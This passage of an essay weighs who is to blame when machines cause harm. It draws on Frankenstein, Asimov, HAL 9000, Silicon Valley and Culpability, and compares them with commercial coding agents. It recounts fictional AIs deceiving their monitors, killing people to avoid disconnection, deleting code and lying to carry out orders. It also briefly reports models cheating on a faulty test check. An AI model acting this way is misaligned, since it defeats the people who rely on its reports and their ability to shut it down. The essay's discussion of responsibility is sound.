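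Fantasy Literature's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects by Ted Chiang* criticizes the novella's clumsy jumps in time, such as "Another year passes." The jumps are abrupt, but they also show how repetitive Ana's duty is. She has to keep choosing Jax over easier jobs and a simpler life, long after most people would have suspended him.

Still, the plot of *Frankenstein* isn't evidence that a neglected creation would kill. Shelley chose that outcome, and another novelist could have written a creature that had loving parents and killed the same people. Johnston remarks that Shelley never tells readers what Victor should have done differently.

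### Where commercial software differs

The stories present the creature, the robots and the digients as beings that can be wronged. If Victor had destroyed the creature on the first night, he might have saved several lives, but he would also have killed someone who had done nothing wrong. A provider that shuts down a dangerous coding agent, by contrast, protects its customers and probably wrongs nobody. Providers therefore need to adapt Latour's advice to care for technologies as one would for children. Caring for a coding agent mostly means caring for the people it affects, by watching for failures, fixing them, telling customers about them and sometimes withdrawing the product.

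*Frankenstein* also has no character who corresponds to the developer. Victor has no customers, and nobody else gives the creature instructions. *R.U.R.* has customers, but they appear mainly through the many orders they place. Chiang's story is the closest of the three to commercial software, because a company designs the digients and then depends on strangers to raise them.

A provider can update every copy of its agent at once, so it has less excuse than Victor for letting a known fault continue. But it can also go out of business, as Blue Gamma does. An employer that still relied on the agent would then have nobody to repair the fault, and nobody who had chosen to stay, as Ana does.

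Late in Chiang's story, Ana meets a company that wants highly intelligent digients as employees. She concludes that it wants something that responds like a person but isn't owed what a person is owed. She can't supply that, because her digient Jax became what he is through years of being treated as someone who mattered. Providers of coding agents appear to have built something fairly close to what the company wanted. If their agents can't be wronged, this arrangement is good for the developer, who can close a session without having to consider the agent's interests.

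## Stories about machines that carry out orders

In many other stories, somebody already has the kind of worker that the company in Chiang's story wants and gives it an order that leads to disaster. Unlike in *Frankenstein*, the trouble starts with an instruction, so the person who gave it is the obvious one to blame.

### Getting what you asked for

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control systems, thought old tales about magic had already described the danger of automatic machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) recalls the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water. The broom obeys, but the boy can't stop it, and he nearly drowns before his master returns. Wiener's industrial version is a bottle factory programmed to produce as much as possible. Its owner may go bankrupt, surrounded by bottles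 nobody will buy, before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener's main point is that magic delivers exactly what people ask for, whether or not they meant it, and he expected machines to do the same. But the apprentice's worst problem is that he has no way to tell the broom to stop, rather than how he worded his order. Wiener saw this danger too, and wrote in his later book *God & Golem, Inc.* that he would hate to ride in the first car that steered itself by photoelectric devices, unless it had a handle he could use to take over before it hit a tree.

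In the invented deletion, the developer asked the agent to clear out the old *test* records. A literal agent would have left the customers' records alone, so this isn't a story about a wish granted too literally. The approval request also gave the developer Wiener's handle, a way to stop the machine, but the developer didn't use it.

The grimmest tale Wiener retells is Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, in which old Mr White wishes on an enchanted paw for £200 to pay off the house. The next day a man from the firm that employs the Whites' son tells the couple that he has died in the machinery. The firm denies all responsibility but offers them £200. The man asks them to understand that he is "merely obeying orders".

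Wiener places the fault in the wording of Mr White's wish, which left out the condition that he didn't want the money at the cost of his son's life. Yet the soldier who brought the paw from India says that its wishes come true so naturally that people could put them down to coincidence. If this one was a coincidence, the wish did nothing, and only what happened at the factory can explain the death. Even if the paw works, somebody may have left a dangerous machine unguarded. Nobody in the story asks about that, and Wiener mentions the firm's denial but doesn't pursue it.

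The same criticism applies to many stories about literal-minded machines. If the lesson is always to choose your words more carefully, it hardly involves the machine's owner.

### A casual order and an angry one

Isaac Asimov's robots have three laws built into their brains:

1. A robot must not injure a person, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey people, unless an order conflicts with the First Law.
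3. It must protect itself, unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

In Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), two engineers, Powell and Donovan, go to Mercury to reopen a mine. The equipment that shields their station from the sun is failing, and they need selenium to repair it. Donovan tells a robot called Speedy to get some and where to find it. Five hours later Speedy is running in circles around the selenium pool, and he quotes Gilbert and Sullivan when the men get close.

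Powell works out that the laws act as forces of varying strength. Donovan gave the order casually, so it pulls Speedy only weakly towards the pool. The manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law in this model because the robot was expensive, and gases near the pool corrode iron, so the danger pushes him away strongly. Speedy keeps circling at the distance where the two forces balance. The men try to drive him off this path by creating more of the gas, but he soon drifts back. Finally Powell walks out into the deadly sunlight, and the First Law makes Speedy rescue him.

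Powell says it wasn't Speedy's fault, and he avoids accusing Donovan, insisting that he is only stating facts. He is right about Speedy, who could not weigh the laws any differently. Donovan was a little careless, since he treated the errand as routine when both their lives depended on it. But the manufacturer made the more important choice, which was to protect a costly robot by making it less ready to obey. The engineers then had to rely on that robot in a place where disobedience could kill them.

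In Asimov's story, Donovan complains about the people above him before he knows what is wrong with Speedy. He calls it criminal to have sent him and Powell with only one robot. Powell reminds him that they had decided together to do the repairs themselves, and neither man raises the matter again.

At the end Donovan orders Speedy to get the selenium at all costs, this time from a different pool, and Speedy is back in 42 minutes. His success suggests that the first order was badly worded, but the change of pool may also have helped.

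In *Little Lost Robot*, Asimov (1947) gives the employer a much larger part. Staff at a military research station sometimes have to work in weak radiation for short, harmless periods, but their robots keep rushing in to save them, and stronger fields destroy the robots' brains. The manufacturer, US Robots, therefore follows a secret government order to build a few robots with only half of the First Law, which must not harm people but don't have to rescue them. Because the public distrusts robots, the company hides the change by leaving serial numbers off the entire model.

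One of these robots annoys Gerald Black, a technician who is behind schedule. He swears at it and tells it to go and lose itself. It hides among 62 identical robots on a cargo ship, and all 63 deny being the missing one when questioned. LitCharts' *I, Robot*, a study guide, recounts how the company's robot psychologist, Susan Calvin, eventually tricks it into revealing itself. It then tries to attack her, still insisting that it was told to be lost and must obey.

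Calvin's colleague Peter Bogert thinks the robot lied only to carry out an urgent order from the person best placed to give one, and he rather admires how well it did so. Calvin thinks it lied because it resented the insults and wanted to prove itself superior. If she is right, a politer order might have prevented the attack, but Black had no reason to think so, because people don't expect a machine to take offence.

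LitCharts blames people in general for not understanding what they have created or thinking through the consequences. That is lenient on Black, who deserves some leniency because people make bad-tempered remarks when they're tired. But it is too lenient on everyone else. Particular officials asked for a weaker safeguard, and US Robots supplied it for a rental fee and hid it from its own leading expert. They also chose to leave off the serial numbers as a disguise, which turned Black's remark into an emergency. Calvin finally insists on destroying the modified robots, and General Kallner, who heads the project that wanted them, agrees.

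### Four thousand pounds of beef

Son of Anton, an AI in the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, is much closer to a coding agent. Its creator is Gilfoyle, a programmer at the start-up Pied Piper. Morrow's *AI can get you hamburgers, thousands of them if you’re not careful* describes a 2019 episode in which Gilfoyle asks it to find cheap burgers for the office lunch, and 4,000 pounds of raw beef patties arrive. He also asks it to debug some software, and it deletes the software. Gilfoyle suggests that it may have done this because it was the most efficient way to remove every bug, which he calls "technically and statistically correct". He adds that nobody will ever know for sure, because the AI is a black box.

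Richard, who runs Pied Piper, responds by banning the AI from any more of the company's work. Morrow asks whether the AI is to blame for not solving the problem as a person would. It probably isn't, but Gilfoyle's explanation also excuses him too easily. He could have limited what the AI could delete, or kept a copy of the code, without knowing why the AI deleted it. In *God & Golem, Inc.*, Wiener describes people he calls gadget worshippers, who avoid responsibility for a dangerous decision by handing it to a device that seems objective but that they can't fully understand. Gilfoyle is usually more careful than that, but he was responsible for the missing code, and saying "we'll never know" helps him avoid blame.

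He was using the AI because he had no time. Pied Piper's engineers are working in shifts and sleeping on cots to meet a deadline. The A.V. Club's *Silicon Valley takes a late series gamble* (2019) points out that Richard is lying to the staff to keep them working unreasonable hours. He hides from them that the deal they are working towards has fallen through. Richard bans the machine, although his own schedule had made it tempting to use.

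The ban ends when the company's network fails at a festival and Richard gives a version of the AI full access to the network, which horrifies Gilfoyle. After a frightening crash, the network works better than ever. Anyone judging Richard's decision that evening would have called it a triumph. In the final episode, the team discovers that the improved system can break encryption and sabotages its own launch to keep the system from the public.

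### An order to keep a secret

HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has instructions that it cannot reconcile, whereas Black's robot could carry out his careless order. Arthur C. Clarke wrote the novel (1968) while working on the film with its director, Stanley Kubrick. HAL runs a spaceship bound for the outer planets. When it reports a fault in an antenna unit that turns out to be fine, the astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole begin to doubt it. HAL kills Poole and three hibernating colleagues, and Bowman shuts it down.

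The film never explains why HAL turns against the crew. Clarke's novel does, and his sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), returns to the question through Dr Chandra, the scientist who taught HAL. HAL's basic purpose was to process information without distorting or concealing it, but it also had orders to hide the real aim of the mission from Bowman and Poole. Chandra thinks this conflict made HAL hostile to the people monitoring it from Earth, so it invented a fault to cut the radio link. He can only guess that HAL then saw killing the crew as the way out of the conflict. In the first novel, HAL has another motive because it regards disconnection as death.

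In the 1984 film of *2010*, Chandra blames people who find it easy to lie and who ordered HAL to lie too. The order came from the National Security Council. Heywood Floyd, the official associated with the original mission, protests that he didn't know.

Chandra is persuasive about how the trouble began. Whoever added the order to keep a secret changed how a safety-critical machine worked, apparently without asking anyone who understood it. But the conflict between the two orders explains HAL's lie about the antenna better than it explains four deaths. HAL could have told Mission Control that it was unable to follow both orders. In the coding tests with a faulty check, some models similarly reported the contradiction instead of cheating.

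Perhaps HAL had no way of refusing. If so, its designers are also partly responsible, because they let it control the crew's air without giving it a safe way to object. Chandra has reasons to avoid that point, since he is fond of HAL and blaming Washington clears both HAL and himself.

### Harmless errands and a murder

In *Little Lost Robot*, Calvin explains how a robot with half of the First Law could kill. It drops a heavy weight above somebody, knowing that it can catch the weight in time, so it has not yet done any harm. Then it decides not to catch the weight, and its shortened law doesn't require it to. This robot knows about both steps. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), Asimov divides the steps among robots so that none of them knows their combined result.

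The detective Elijah Baley travels to the planet Solaria, where robots do all the work, to investigate the murder of a scientist named Rikaine Delmarre. SuperSummary, a study guide, describes how Baley gets a roboticist, Jothan Leebig, to explain a weakness in the First Law, which covers only harm that the robot knows about. Two robots with separate, innocent instructions could therefore carry out a murder together. Leebig is behind all three attacks in the novel.

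| Victim | What the robots do | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Delmarre, who dies | One detaches its arm and hands it to his wife, Gladia, during a quarrel | That she will hit him with it |
| Hannis Gruer, Solaria's head of security | Two of them get a drink to him | That it contains poison |
| Baley, whom the arrow misses | One hands an arrow to a child who is practising archery | That somebody has poisoned the tip |

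The robots all obey the First Law as far as they understand it, but it protects nobody. Making the law stricter wouldn't help much. If it ruled out every action that might contribute to an injury, no robot could serve a drink. The robots lack information, and Leebig makes sure they don't get it.

Floridi's theory also deals with neutral acts that add up to harm, but the crimes on Solaria are an easier case. Leebig knew what the pieces were for, so blaming him requires no new idea of responsibility. For a harder case, suppose one team asks a coding agent to copy customer records into a shared folder for testing, and another team asks a different agent to publish the folder. Both requests are reasonable and, unlike on Solaria, nobody planned the harm, though somebody may still have been careless in not checking what the folder contained.

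Baley blames Leebig, who kills himself before anyone can arrest him. The blame seems right for the poison and the arrow, but Delmarre's death is more complicated because Gladia struck the blow herself. Baley conceals this because he believes the Solarian way of life had driven her to a breakdown. Leebig arranged for her to have a weapon when she was angry, but she may still have had a choice about using it. She remembers nothing, but she blacked out after the blow, so her memory loss doesn't prove that she had lost control before it.

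Leebig was also working on spaceships with robot brains, which would attack other ships without realising that there were people inside. Fandom's *The Naked Sun* notes that Baley sees this could lead to robots that fight wars. A maker who builds this ignorance into the design doesn't need to trick a robot one errand at a time.

### A program that outlives its author

Unlike Leebig, the man who gives the instructions in Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon* (2006) is dead by the time the machine follows them. Matthew Sobol, a wealthy designer of computer games, dies of brain cancer and leaves behind a program that monitors the news for reports of his death. When it finds one, it begins to act, killing two programmers from his company and later recruiting people to work for it. The program reacts to events according to rules that Sobol wrote in advance, much like the characters in his games, and has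 no humanlike mind.

In the story, the program frames Peter Sebeck, the detective who investigated the first deaths. A court sentences him to death for them, while the authorities call the whole thing a hoax. The verdict is unjustified because Sebeck had no control over the program.

The case against Sobol is much stronger. He chose the targets, understood what his program would do and made sure that nobody could ask him to stop it. He is dead and cannot be punished, but he is no less to blame, so this is not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense.

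The dead man who wrote the instructions isn't the only one responsible, though. The program depends on human recruits, who can refuse in a way that Leebig's robots couldn't. Some of them act under threat, which may partly excuse them. Others join because they like the power it gives them, and they are responsible for what they do next.

Most instructions that stay in force after their author has gone are mundane. For example, a developer might set up an agent to delete inactive accounts every night and then leave the company. A year later, the company changes its definition of "inactive", and the agent deletes the accounts of paying customers. The order was sensible when the developer gave it, but the company kept it running and should have been checking whether it still made sense.

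### A family in a self-driving car

In Bruce Holsinger's novel *Culpability* (2025), the Cassidy-Shaw family let their minivan drive them to a sports tournament, and on the way it hits an oncoming car and kills the elderly couple inside. The story has no murderer and hardly any order for the machine to carry out. According to the *Washington Independent Review of Books*, 17-year-old Charlie was in the driver's seat, and his father, Noah, sat beside him working on a laptop. His mother, Lorelei Shaw, an expert on AI, was in the back with his sisters, Alice, 13, and Izzy, 10.

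Holsinger began with the idea of a family in a car accident. He told Pollok, in *Desperate Efficiency*, that he made the car self-driving to explore a nonhuman side of responsibility. According to Tapper, in *Dead Ahead*, the driving system at first appears to be at fault, but the children's memories of the crash turn out to differ. Just before the collision, one of the girls screamed and Charlie grabbed the wheel from the AI, according to Apple Books' *Culpability (Oprah’s Book Club)*.

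Wiener wanted a handle for taking over before the car hit a tree. Charlie had one and used it, and two people died. The van might have avoided the other car if he had left it alone, or he may have taken over too late to make any difference. Charlie hadn't been watching the road, and a person needs to do that for the handle to be useful.

Bookishelf's *Culpability by Bruce Holsinger* lists what each of them did wrong:

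- Charlie was texting while the van drove itself.
- Alice saw him doing it and said nothing.
- Noah was absorbed in his work when he should have been supervising his son.
- Lorelei had helped to design the system that failed to prevent the crash.

Bookishelf praises Holsinger for making every character culpable to some degree instead of creating a villain. Kirkus Reviews (2025) observes that when something bad happens in the novel, someone has nearly always been staring at a phone. Holsinger also includes passages from a book by Lorelei on whether artificial minds can be culpable, a question she has thought about professionally for years before it affects her family.

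All four contributed, but they are not all to blame in the same way. Charlie had the job of watching the road. Noah was the adult beside him, and a parent who lets a teenager supervise a machine should also supervise the teenager. Alice is 13 and had no such job. Speaking up might have saved two lives, and she may feel guilty about that for years, but it would be harsh to hold her responsible for the deaths.

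Lorelei's share of the responsibility is the hardest to judge. No system prevents every crash, so helping to design one that later fails to prevent a crash isn't wrong in itself. It would matter whether she knew of a weakness that made this crash more likely, and whether she warned anybody, including the son she let sit behind the wheel.

Holsinger's cleverest decision is to put the designer in the van. Because she is the driver's mother, she also spends the following week in a rented house with the driver and has to face what happened. Her presence is the least realistic part of the accident. After most crashes, the designers are far away and may never learn the victims' names.

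The police have no such connection to work with. Publishers Weekly's *Culpability* reports that the police hint that the van's digital records may point to Charlie, and that Noah, a lawyer, hires an expensive defence attorney for him. Such records can show the second when someone took hold of the wheel, but they are much less likely to show how much attention a design team decided, years earlier, to expect from the person in the driver's seat. An investigation that starts with these records will therefore probably reach Charlie, who is 17, before it reaches the designers.
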